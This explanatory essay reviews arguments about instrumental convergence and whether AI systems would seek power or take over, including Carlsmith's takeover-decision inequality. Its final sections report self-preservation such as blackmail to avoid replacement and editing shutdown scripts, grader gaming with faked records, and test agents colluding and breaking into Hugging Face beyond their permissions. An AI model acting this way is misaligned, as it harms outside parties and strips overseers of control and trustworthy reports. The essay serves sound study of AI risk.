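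Krakovna and Kramar consider every reward function that would make the agent's behavior in training optimal. Rewards for states the agent never visited in training did not affect its behavior there, so shuffling them produces other goals that fit the training equally well. The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. In their model, it collects the shutdown reward only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. If a sufficiently patient agent could revisit *n* states often enough for this to matter, at least *n* times as many of these goals make it refuse shutdown as accept it. It therefore refuses under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals, or 90% if there are nine such states.

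Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that the result needs: rewards are never negative, the agent can't return to any state it knew from training, and training picks a goal at random from all those that fit. Thorstad objects to the assumption of a random choice, and CoinRun is evidence against it. Countless strange goals fit the training in that game, but the agent learned the simple goal of running to the end. Training seems to favor some goals over others even when all of them fit equally well. We can't tell whether it favors safe ones by counting the goals that fit.

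Dreamland is a problem here too. The *n* states could include ones in which the AI refuses to shut down and counts sheep.

### What random desires favor

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what developers could predict about a superintelligence if they had no idea what it would want. He calls the superintelligence Sia and gives her random desires by assigning each way the world might turn out a random number for how much she would like it. All the numbers have the same expected value, each is as likely to be above that value by a given amount as below it, and learning one number gives no information about the others.

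Gallow points out that a billion dollars would be useful to him but isn't worth pursuing. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

If Sia has a single choice between two acts, with no further choices to follow, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the acts are exterminating humanity and dancing the Macarena. With *n* acts, the probability that she chooses any given one is at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. These probabilities are worrying when one of the acts is extermination, but they follow from the assumption that her desires are random, and they would be the same for any harmless act.

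Gallow did find that random desires favor some kinds of choice:

- **Leaving less to chance.** The value of a gamble is an average over its possible results, so it is usually middling. A certain result is more often very good or very bad, and so it is more often the best option available. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable act about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. (This result also assumes that her desires follow a bell curve.)
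- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can choose between prizes *a* and *b* with her present desires, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. She has three results to compare, and two of them require her to keep her desires. If each is equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps them two times in three.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose a game offers Sia one of ten prizes each day and ends as soon as she takes one. She takes the first prize only if it is her favorite of the ten, so nine times in ten she waits.

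The preference for later choices agrees with Turner and colleagues' results, and the preference for keeping desires supports one item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute that item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's claim is weaker than the one they reject. He says only that, in many simple decisions, random desires more often favor keeping one's desires than changing them.

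He found no general preference for survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. Sia could want more choices without wanting to survive. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. Far more of her possible plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play.

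Gallow's results also don't show that Sia would probably attack humans. Humans might threaten her future choices, but they also create choices for her, because dealing with other agents requires decisions. And an act can be more likely than its alternatives but still very unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly say something else.

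Gallow's conclusions depend on letting Sia care about everything, including how she spends her time on the way to a result. She might refuse to take over the world because she would rather keep calculating pi. That is a real possibility, but developers mostly train AI systems to bring about particular results, and an AI that cared mainly about results would be easier to predict.

### Tarsney's defense of the thesis

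Tarsney replied in 2025 to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He wanted a more general argument than Turner and colleagues', one that did not require goals to be sums of rewards over time.

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points and chance decides at others, and every path leads to a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, and so gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. *L*(*t*) is the set of lotteries the agent can still get from position *t* in the tree, and the agent has more power when it can get a wider range of them.

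Tarsney's random agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are assigned at random, with no outcome more likely than another to be good. The agent could have any goal except indifference between all outcomes. If it likes two options equally, it picks one at random. Tarsney then compares two positions, *t*<sub>i</sub> and *t*<sub>j</sub>, using two definitions of power.

The weaker definition is inclusion. The agent has more power at *t*<sub>i</sub> if it can get every lottery there that it could get at *t*<sub>j</sub>, and at least one more. His Proposition 1 is that a random agent is then more likely to choose *t*<sub>i</sub>:

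if *L*(*t*<sub>j</sub>) ⊂ *L*(*t*<sub>i</sub>), then Pr(agent chooses *t*<sub>i</sub>) > 1/2

The extra lotteries can't hurt the agent, because it can ignore them, and for some goals one of them will be better than anything at *t*<sub>j</sub>. The probability is less than 1 because for other goals the extra lotteries are useless and the agent doesn't care which position it gets.

The stronger definition is interiority, which requires *t*<sub>i</sub> to offer more room in every direction. Suppose that at *t*<sub>j</sub> the agent can pick any one of three outcomes and give it a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. At *t*<sub>i</sub> it can give its pick a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. Whatever the agent wants, it does better at *t*<sub>i</sub>. Proposition 2 is that a random agent is certain to choose it:

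if *L*(*t*<sub>j</sub>) ⊂ interior of *L*(*t*<sub>i</sub>), then Pr(agent chooses *t*<sub>i</sub>) = 1

To prove this, Tarsney takes the best lottery at *t*<sub>j</sub> and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The improved lottery is still available at *t*<sub>i</sub>, because *t*<sub>i</sub> leaves room around the original lottery in every direction. It also follows that the agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach *t*<sub>i</sub>.

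These results give some support to Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have had the same one by surviving and doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power. Free information also gives it at least as much power, because it can always ignore what it learns. (I. J. Good, who wrote about the "last invention", proved a closely related theorem.)

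Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so is anything else you get that way, even birthday candles. Tarsney's definitions don't mention what the agent wants, so they avoid the worst form of this problem. He admits, though, that they rarely apply exactly, since nearly every real choice opens some possibilities and closes others. So he adds two looser definitions, which compare positions after relabeling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues shuffle rewards.

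| Definition of power | The agent has more power at *t*<sub>i</sub> than at *t*<sub>j</sub> if | How often a random agent chooses *t*<sub>i</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | *L*(*t*<sub>i</sub>) contains all of *L*(*t*<sub>j</sub>) and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | *L*(*t*<sub>j</sub>) is in the interior of *L*(*t*<sub>i</sub>) | Always (with probability 1) |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabeling the outcomes | At least half the time |
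| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabeling the outcomes | More than half the time |

Even the looser definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proved that no definition could rank every pair and still predict what a random agent will tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of power. If there are ten possible outcomes, an agent in one position can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent in the other position can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

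Suppose an agent must choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out one of ten outcomes, and the second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4. In both, the remaining outcomes are equally likely. An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, does better in the first position, where ruling out the bad outcome guarantees it a value of 1 rather than an expected 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, does better in the second, where it can expect 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which position a random agent is likely to choose therefore depends on whether easy-to-please agents are more common than hard-to-please ones, and someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals can't know that.

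Tarsney's reply therefore concedes a good deal to the critics. He also leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and whether some will be averse to seeking power.

The prediction is stronger for an AI that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the AI wants, no other position can be better, because absolute power makes every possible lottery available. This removes the trade-offs that make other positions hard to compare. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in their value. An AI would be much harder to predict in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

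One agent can have power without depriving another of it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. In his sense, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it. Similarly, an AI whose goals conflicted with human goals could be sure of achieving its own only if humans couldn't prevent it. Tarsney leaves it to others to work out formally when seeking power means disempowering someone else.

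Seeking absolute power may also be too risky to be worthwhile. Suppose a bid for absolute power gives an agent its best outcome, worth 1, if it succeeds and its worst, worth 0, if it fails. An agent that can expect 0.95 without making the bid should try only if its chance of success is above 95%, while one that can expect only 0.1 should try if its chance is above 10%.

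## Would such an AI want enough power to displace humanity?

An agent can find power useful without pursuing it, and can pursue it without going far enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad argues that each step therefore needs separate support.

To predict whether an agent will pursue something useful to its goals, we need to know what else it values and how much. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might compromise these values occasionally, but he won't abandon them for a large gain.

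Even if an AI would pursue some power, it takes a further argument to show that it would pursue enough to displace humanity. Thorstad wants his salary every month, and most people pursue money too, but few rob banks and almost none try to gain total and permanent control over humanity. This is partly because they expect they would fail, but most also find the prospect unappealing.

This example depends on Thorstad having scruples, and an AI might not have any. The theorems about power-seeking don't show that AI systems would seek enough power to displace humanity, so the case that they would depends largely on what kinds of goals they will have.

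### Pursuing a goal without maximizing it

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), questions whether AI systems will have goals in the dangerous sense. The usual argument applies to a utility maximizer, which scores every outcome on a single scale and always picks the action with the highest expected score. A maximizer has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage. Two maximizers can conflict even if their goals are compatible. If one wants everything to be red and the other wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both, but the two may still fight over the energy to make them.

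Maximizing a goal perfectly would take more computation than any physical system can perform, so Grace calls all real goal-directed systems pseudo-agents. A thermostat is a very weak pseudo-agent. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system much closer to a maximizer might keep your room at 68 degrees by paying for research, influencing your culture and building a vast mining empire.

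Grace thinks weak pseudo-agents could do a lot of useful work. She imagines a robot that keeps a house tidy through an enormous number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It never searches for new ways to make the house tidy, so it has no reason to consider getting rid of the people who live there.

Customers might prefer such systems. If maximizers do serious damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, that is a good reason not to buy one. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. (Grace does expect companies to build more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, because some of the harm would fall on others.)

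Grace also doubts Omohundro's suggestion that an inconsistent system would reliably turn itself into a maximizer. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it values oranges and pears and decides to like them equally, but its preferences still go in a circle. She guesses that such repairs succeed more often than they fail, but she doesn't know.

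Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that the danger comes from the difficulty of the task. An AI can drive a car across town without unusual methods. But an AI that can reliably do something humanity currently can't, such as preventing all diseases, must find methods that people haven't found, whether or not it is a maximizer. They expect most of these methods to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to make tasks harder. For example, once one party has an AI that wins elections by placing advertisements, the other party needs an AI that can beat it.

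Hard tasks do need new methods, but how much power those methods involve varies a great deal. An AI could prove a difficult theorem in a very strange way using only computing time. Preventing all diseases would take laboratories and the cooperation of patients. An election is a contest for influence over people, so an AI that is extremely good at winning elections is already good at gaining power. Grace's objection is therefore much more reassuring about some uses of AI than about others.

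### Short-term goals

Grace argues that an AI needs long-term goals before it has a reason to take over the world. A person who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of her, for example, shouldn't spend the time building up a fortune to invest in better chess-playing. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so Grace sees limited economic reason to train AI systems with very long-term goals.

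A model in Saklakov (2026), *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows how much this can matter. An AI gets one unit of reward per turn while it is running, and on each turn there is a probability *q* that humans permanently switch it off. It can instead take over, which means giving up that turn's reward and paying a one-time cost *C*, after which nobody can switch it off. With a discount factor *γ*, the two options are worth:

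Cooperating: 1 / [1 − *γ*(1 − *q*)]

Taking over: *γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*

Suppose *q* is 1%. If *γ* is 0.99, so that a reward 69 turns away is worth half as much as one now, cooperating is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*. The AI takes over unless *C* is more than about 49 turns' worth of reward. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward loses half its value in about seven turns. Cooperating is then worth about 9.2 and taking over at most 9, so the AI cooperates even if *C* is zero.

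A takeover would take time, which makes short-term goals safer still. Carlsmith points out that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computers useful but may not have time to hack into them. He doesn't see a strong commercial case for AI systems that care about the unlimited future, but customers do want help growing a company over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. An AI could also acquire a long-term goal by accident, for example if it learned an idea of harmlessness that included preventing harm in the distant future.

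Jenner and Treutlein think an AI's goals need to extend only a few years ahead to be dangerous. If an AI could take over within a year, which they think is more time than it would need, taking over might be the most natural way to achieve its goals for the next few years. So short-term goals protect humans only if a takeover would be slow, and a more capable AI could probably take over faster.

### Values that are almost right

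Even an AI with long-term goals might be harmless if its values were close enough to human ones. Grace points out that people disagree with each other, and would probably still disagree after a lot of reflection, so human values cover a range. If an AI's values fell within that range, a future it controlled might be no worse, on average, than one controlled by other humans. Incentives widen the range of safe values further, since even particularly evil people mostly behave well when it is in their interest.

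Grace disagrees with Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. He argued that if a description of what people want left out boredom, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever. She replies that a face looks very wrong without a nose, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave the nose out. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. An AI that learned values from a large amount of data would be unlikely to make such a mistake.

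Jenner and Treutlein answer that an AI's values could be slightly wrong in two very different ways. Let *U* be the true value of each outcome and *U*′ the value the AI gives it. If the two never differ by more than a small amount *ε*, the AI will do almost as well as possible. Suppose it picks outcome *a*, while the truly best outcome is *b*. Then

*U*(*a*) ≥ *U*′(*a*) − *ε* ≥ *U*′(*b*) − *ε* ≥ *U*(*b*) − 2*ε*.

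The middle step holds because the AI prefers *a* by its own values. At worst, people lose 2*ε*.

The AI's values might instead match human values in ordinary situations but be completely wrong in a few others. Jenner and Treutlein give the example of an AI that hacks every sensor so that everything looks fine to the humans watching. If people train it by approving of whatever looks good to them, they will approve of this too. An AI that searches hard for the outcome with the highest score may find the cases where the score is wrong.

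They also point out that an image generator can produce new faces much like the ones in its training data, but if a program searches for the image that a face detector rates as most face-like, the result isn't a face. A superhuman AI would have to go beyond its examples, because nobody has examples of superhuman performance to train it on.

This is a good reply to Grace, though it applies mainly to an AI that searches very hard for the best outcome by its own standards. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith accepts that optimizing slightly wrong long-term values extremely hard would produce a nearly worthless world. But he thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that an AI can do this reliably even if its reasons are strange. Similarly, a program that recognizes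 cats can be useful even though it sometimes makes mistakes no human would make.

He admits that an AI with long-term goals might look for a way to gain power that its refusals don't cover. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy". For example, a system that won't kill anyone itself might be willing to design another system that will.

### How training can produce the wrong goals

Developers could fail to get even this modest kind of safety, because a training method rewards behavior and doesn't directly choose the goals behind it. One way to fail is to reward the wrong thing, which researchers call reward misspecification. Thorstad gives two examples:

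- Researchers wanted an agent to water tomatoes, and rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head.
- Researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top when it let go. It turned the red brick on its end and let it fall.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that worked well during training, which is called goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent did this when it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A third learned to chop down trees as fast as it could where trees were plentiful, and it caused deforestation when researchers moved it to a new environment.

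A wrong goal inside a large AI system could be much harder to notice than a bucket over an agent's head, because researchers can't fully interpret such systems. And as Thorstad notes, an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would be foolish to announce it.

Thorstad accepts that some wrong goals will arise and escape detection, but he doubts they will be wrong enough to make an AI sacrifice humanity. Most of the examples involve very simple systems that had no information about what their designers wanted. A modern language model can explain why it would be silly to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad put Russell's cancer example to GPT-4o and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to reduce suffering and save lives.

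Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language agents help with reward misspecification, goal misgeneralization and the difficulty of interpreting AI systems. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls on a language model to plan and act. Its user states the goal in ordinary language, so nobody has to turn it into a numerical reward, and the program stores its goals and plans as text that people can read. People can therefore predict its behavior much as they predict each other's, from what it seems to want and believe. In a forum version of the paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate that language agents should lower the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned general AI by about a factor of ten, for example from 20% to 2%.

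A factor of ten seems too large. Readable goals are a real advantage over a hidden numerical reward, but they describe what the agent will do only if the text controls its behavior. The language model inside the agent was also trained, and it may have learned tendencies that aren't in the instructions.

### Does understanding a value mean holding it?

GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumors showed that it understood what was wrong with the idea. It doesn't follow that a similar system would refuse if it could carry out the plan. A successful con man understands honesty, because he needs to know what his victims expect from an honest person. Jenner and Treutlein likewise think an AI might know that it isn't doing what humans want. That knowledge would help only if developers knew how to make the AI aim at its best understanding of what they want.

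Carlsmith agrees that an AI can understand a value without being moved by it, but he thinks understanding makes the value more likely to influence its motives. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early, from a vast amount of human writing, and later training can build on these concepts. By contrast, evolution couldn't make our ancestors care about passing on their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes.

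He also thinks that anyone who counts each case of alarming AI behavior as evidence that alignment is hard should, in fairness, count ordinary good behavior, especially in unfamiliar situations, as evidence that it is easier. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* notes that models trained to imitate human text behave in ways that don't fit the classic arguments, most of which predate such models.

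Carlsmith is probably right that an AI's understanding of instructions helps. It nearly rules out disasters in which the AI misunderstands an instruction, but it does much less to rule out an AI that understands the instruction and wants something else. An AI's behavior when it could gain by misbehaving is better evidence about its motives than its answers about hypothetical cases. Carlsmith still thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange, smarter-than-human AI systems to turn down chances to gain power.

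### When would a takeover be worth attempting?

If training leaves an AI with some wrong goals, whether it attempts a takeover depends on its alternatives. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out a way to compare them. The framework applies to an AI that makes plans and carries them out, cares about results far enough ahead, and actually considers taking over. An AI that never considers a takeover might have rejected the idea if it had, or might have liked it. A sociopath, for example, might never think of robbing his elderly neighbor, even though he would be glad to have the money.

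If all these conditions hold, the AI compares its best takeover plan with the best thing it could do without one. Carlsmith describes the comparison in words and assumes that the AI reasons roughly in terms of expected value. In symbols, the AI attempts a takeover if

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *B*

- *p* is the probability that the attempt succeeds, as the AI sees it.
- *S* is how much the AI values the result of success.
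- *F* is how much it values the result of failure.
- *I* is its aversion to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. Carlsmith calls this inhibition.
- *B* is the value of its best alternative.

Carlsmith later applied the framework to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, but even then she would have to hide in another country under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money if it means living in hiding, how much she minds stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how much she likes her present job. Her employer can influence several of these factors without making her morally perfect.

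If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the AI has no aversion to the means, the inequality reduces to *p* > *B*, as in the earlier example of a bid for absolute power. With a 50% chance of success, an AI would leave humanity alone if its lawful alternative were worth 0.9 but attack if that alternative were worth 0.001, even if its goals and abilities were the same in both cases.

The chance of success that each AI needs also depends on the other terms:

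| Situation | Chance of success needed if *B* = 0.9 | Chance needed if *B* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure worth 0, no aversion to the means | Above 90% | Above 0.1% |
| Failure worth 0, aversion of 0.2 | No chance is high enough | Above 20.1% |
| Failure worth −1, no aversion | Above 95% | Above 50.05% |

If an AI has a good alternative to seizing power, even a modest aversion to the methods required would stop it, including when it is certain to succeed. An AI with a poor alternative has almost nothing to lose by trying, so humans would have to rely on its scruples, its fear of something worse than losing everything, or their own ability to defeat it.

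Whether a misaligned AI would try to seize power depends partly on what it could expect otherwise. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay put the value of that alternative at "very close to zero", expecting almost no overlap between the AI's values and ours. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) also says that a misaligned AI would currently have little to lose, because people would quickly modify it or shut it down if it openly pursued a goal such as making paperclips. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that AI systems currently have no right to pursue goals of their own, though researchers disagree about how coherent any such goals are.

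### If a takeover is easy

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments seem simple because they assume that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have almost no reason to worry about failure, and if it disliked one method, it could choose another. The inequality then reduces to *S* > *B*, so the AI would take over if it saw even a slight advantage in having done so.

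Even an AI that wanted only one paperclip might conquer the world just to keep checking that it had made the paperclip. Carlsmith points out that this plan would be much less appealing if the attempt carried a 1% risk of losing the paperclip, and also less appealing if it interrupted something else the AI cared about. He compares such an AI to a person who wants to make one paperclip and spend the week with her family, but who would have to leave them for a month of hacking and building to carry out the plan.

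An AI might not want to take over even if it were certain to succeed. You might enjoy being handed a peaceful and prosperous kingdom, but not if the only way to get it were to destroy it with nuclear weapons first. *S* therefore has to measure how much the AI would value the world it would actually end up ruling. If several AIs took over together, *S* would also have to reflect each one's share.

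Saklakov's model leaves most of this out, because every takeover attempt in it succeeds. His finding that a patient AI would choose confrontation therefore covers only the kind of AI for which that choice is easiest. Tarsney's result that power-seeking is most predictable when absolute power is within reach has the same limit. Neither result shows what an AI would do if it had a 30% chance of success and a reasonably good alternative.

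### Changing how the AI values resources

*S* and *B* measure how much the AI values each result, which may differ greatly from the amount of resources it gets. Forethought imagines an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI is risk-neutral, twice as many resources are worth twice as much to it, so people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice.

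A risk-averse AI values each additional dollar less than the one before. Forethought's main example gives wealth of *w* dollars the value

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>

Suppose an AI values having *x* dollars at 1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>, which never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. A takeover that has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails is then worth almost exactly 0.5. Suppose the AI also thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars, and that otherwise it gets nothing. It prefers the promise if 0.51 × (1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>) is greater than 0.5, which takes only about $394.

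The payment can be this small only because the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. If it were 99.9% sure of winning and 99% sure of being paid, no sum would be enough. Forethought accepts that the approach fails for an AI that is nearly certain of winning, and recommends it mainly for earlier, less powerful systems.

Experiments can test whether training produces this attitude. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if such a description were always in their prompt. They then gave the models hypothetical choices between gambles. One option represented cooperating and had a high chance of a moderate payoff, while another represented rebelling and had a lower chance of a much larger payoff.

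After training, the two Gemma models chose the cooperative option almost as often as they did when given the description, but the two Qwen models improved much less. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, the best-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original kind of question. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which might itself make a takeover less attractive.

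These results suggest that training can change how a model weighs gambles with imaginary money. Deciding whether to overthrow humanity is a very different choice. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether training could make a superintelligence reliably risk-averse in very unfamiliar situations.

### How society affects the calculation

Factors other than training also change the inequality. Better computer security lowers *p*. Wages or property rights for AI systems could raise *B*, and if a rebellious AI would forfeit them, it would have more to lose by failing. A war that wrecked power stations and chip factories would lower *S*. Even *I* depends partly on society, since developers decide which scruples to train into an AI and customers decide which ones they will tolerate.

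People's reactions can also make an attack more likely. In Saklakov's model, a human who realizes that the AI would lose nothing by attacking has a reason to shut it down first. But a higher chance of shutdown makes cooperation worth less to the AI, which gives it more reason to attack.

Carlsmith expects that slightly weaker AI systems will already be improving security and monitoring their successors when the first superintelligence arrives. That would make a takeover harder for a superintelligence acting alone. But if humans depended on those weaker systems for protection and the systems joined the takeover, it could be much more likely to succeed.

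## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show?

AI systems already pursue instrumental goals that people don't want them to. In laboratory tests, some have blackmailed fictional executives or disabled shutdown scripts. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to pass the test. Researchers disagree about whether these cases confirm the argument from instrumental convergence.

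### Blackmail and shutdown tests

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business goal and control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with another AI. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

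Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't measure how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary work. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This difference is evidence against the possibility that the models were just playing along with an obvious test.

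Many of the models objected to being replaced even when the new AI would have the same goal. An agent that valued survival only as a means to its goal should have much less reason to object. The models may instead have picked up a dislike of replacement from human writing, in which characters usually want to live.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether models would resist being shut down in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). It ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model worked through simple problems on a computer and learned partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models altered the shutdown script so that they could finish. In the worst case, a model did this 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Other models rarely resisted.

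This looks like the reasoning of Russell's coffee robot, but instrumental reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing rules, than when it was in the user's message, even though finishing the problems was worth the same in both cases.

Other evidence is reassuring. Google reported in October 2026 that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to. But a developer's own tests can miss a great deal. For example, Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how its Claude Mythos 5 model would behave when it unexpectedly reached the real internet.

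### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The agents didn't have all the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, and OpenAI intended each to work alone and offline. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the required way. Agents given these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

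The most detailed account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a place to leave each other messages and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents then used software flaws and leaked credentials to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face.

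Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time the attack took off, over 90% joined in. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which was already enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the whole effort did nothing to improve the agents' scores.

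### What the agents were after

METR had AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
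| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out work assigned by other agents | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive seemed to be understanding the grader. These numbers are rough because METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied.

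The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials come closest to Bostrom's idea of resource acquisition. They often had no clear plan for how breaking into Hugging Face would help and were looking for anything useful. OpenAI likewise found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing access and information that might help the group. By July 13, the agents had obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, and METR couldn't tell whether they had used it.

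The agents were much less attached to survival. Many volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, because the results might help the others. Agents that had seen their flag too early were easier to recruit because they believed the grader would disqualify them. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

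In Carlsmith's framework, this agent had little to lose because its alternative was poor. Another agent did a similar calculation and reached the opposite conclusion. It had set up a program to report on the grader after its run ended. Minutes before submitting, it deleted the program because it estimated at least a 10% chance that the program would spoil the submission and less than a 5% chance that it would help.

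Bostrom's thesis allows for self-sacrifice, since survival is only a means to an agent's goals and the agent may find a better means. The thesis doesn't explain why the agents cared about each other's scores. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and believes the unauthorized cooperation grew out of that training.

### Did the agents know it was wrong?

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that it had no permission to attack outside systems, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none that told one.

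They did try to cover their tracks, but mostly from the grader. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own actions, all of them small tests of the technique. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive humans. (One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics.)

Some agents refused to take part. Others joined the attack but still objected to certain methods. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped it. These agents were still willing to break into a company, so an aversion to one method, which Carlsmith would count as inhibition, evidently needn't extend to more harmful ones.

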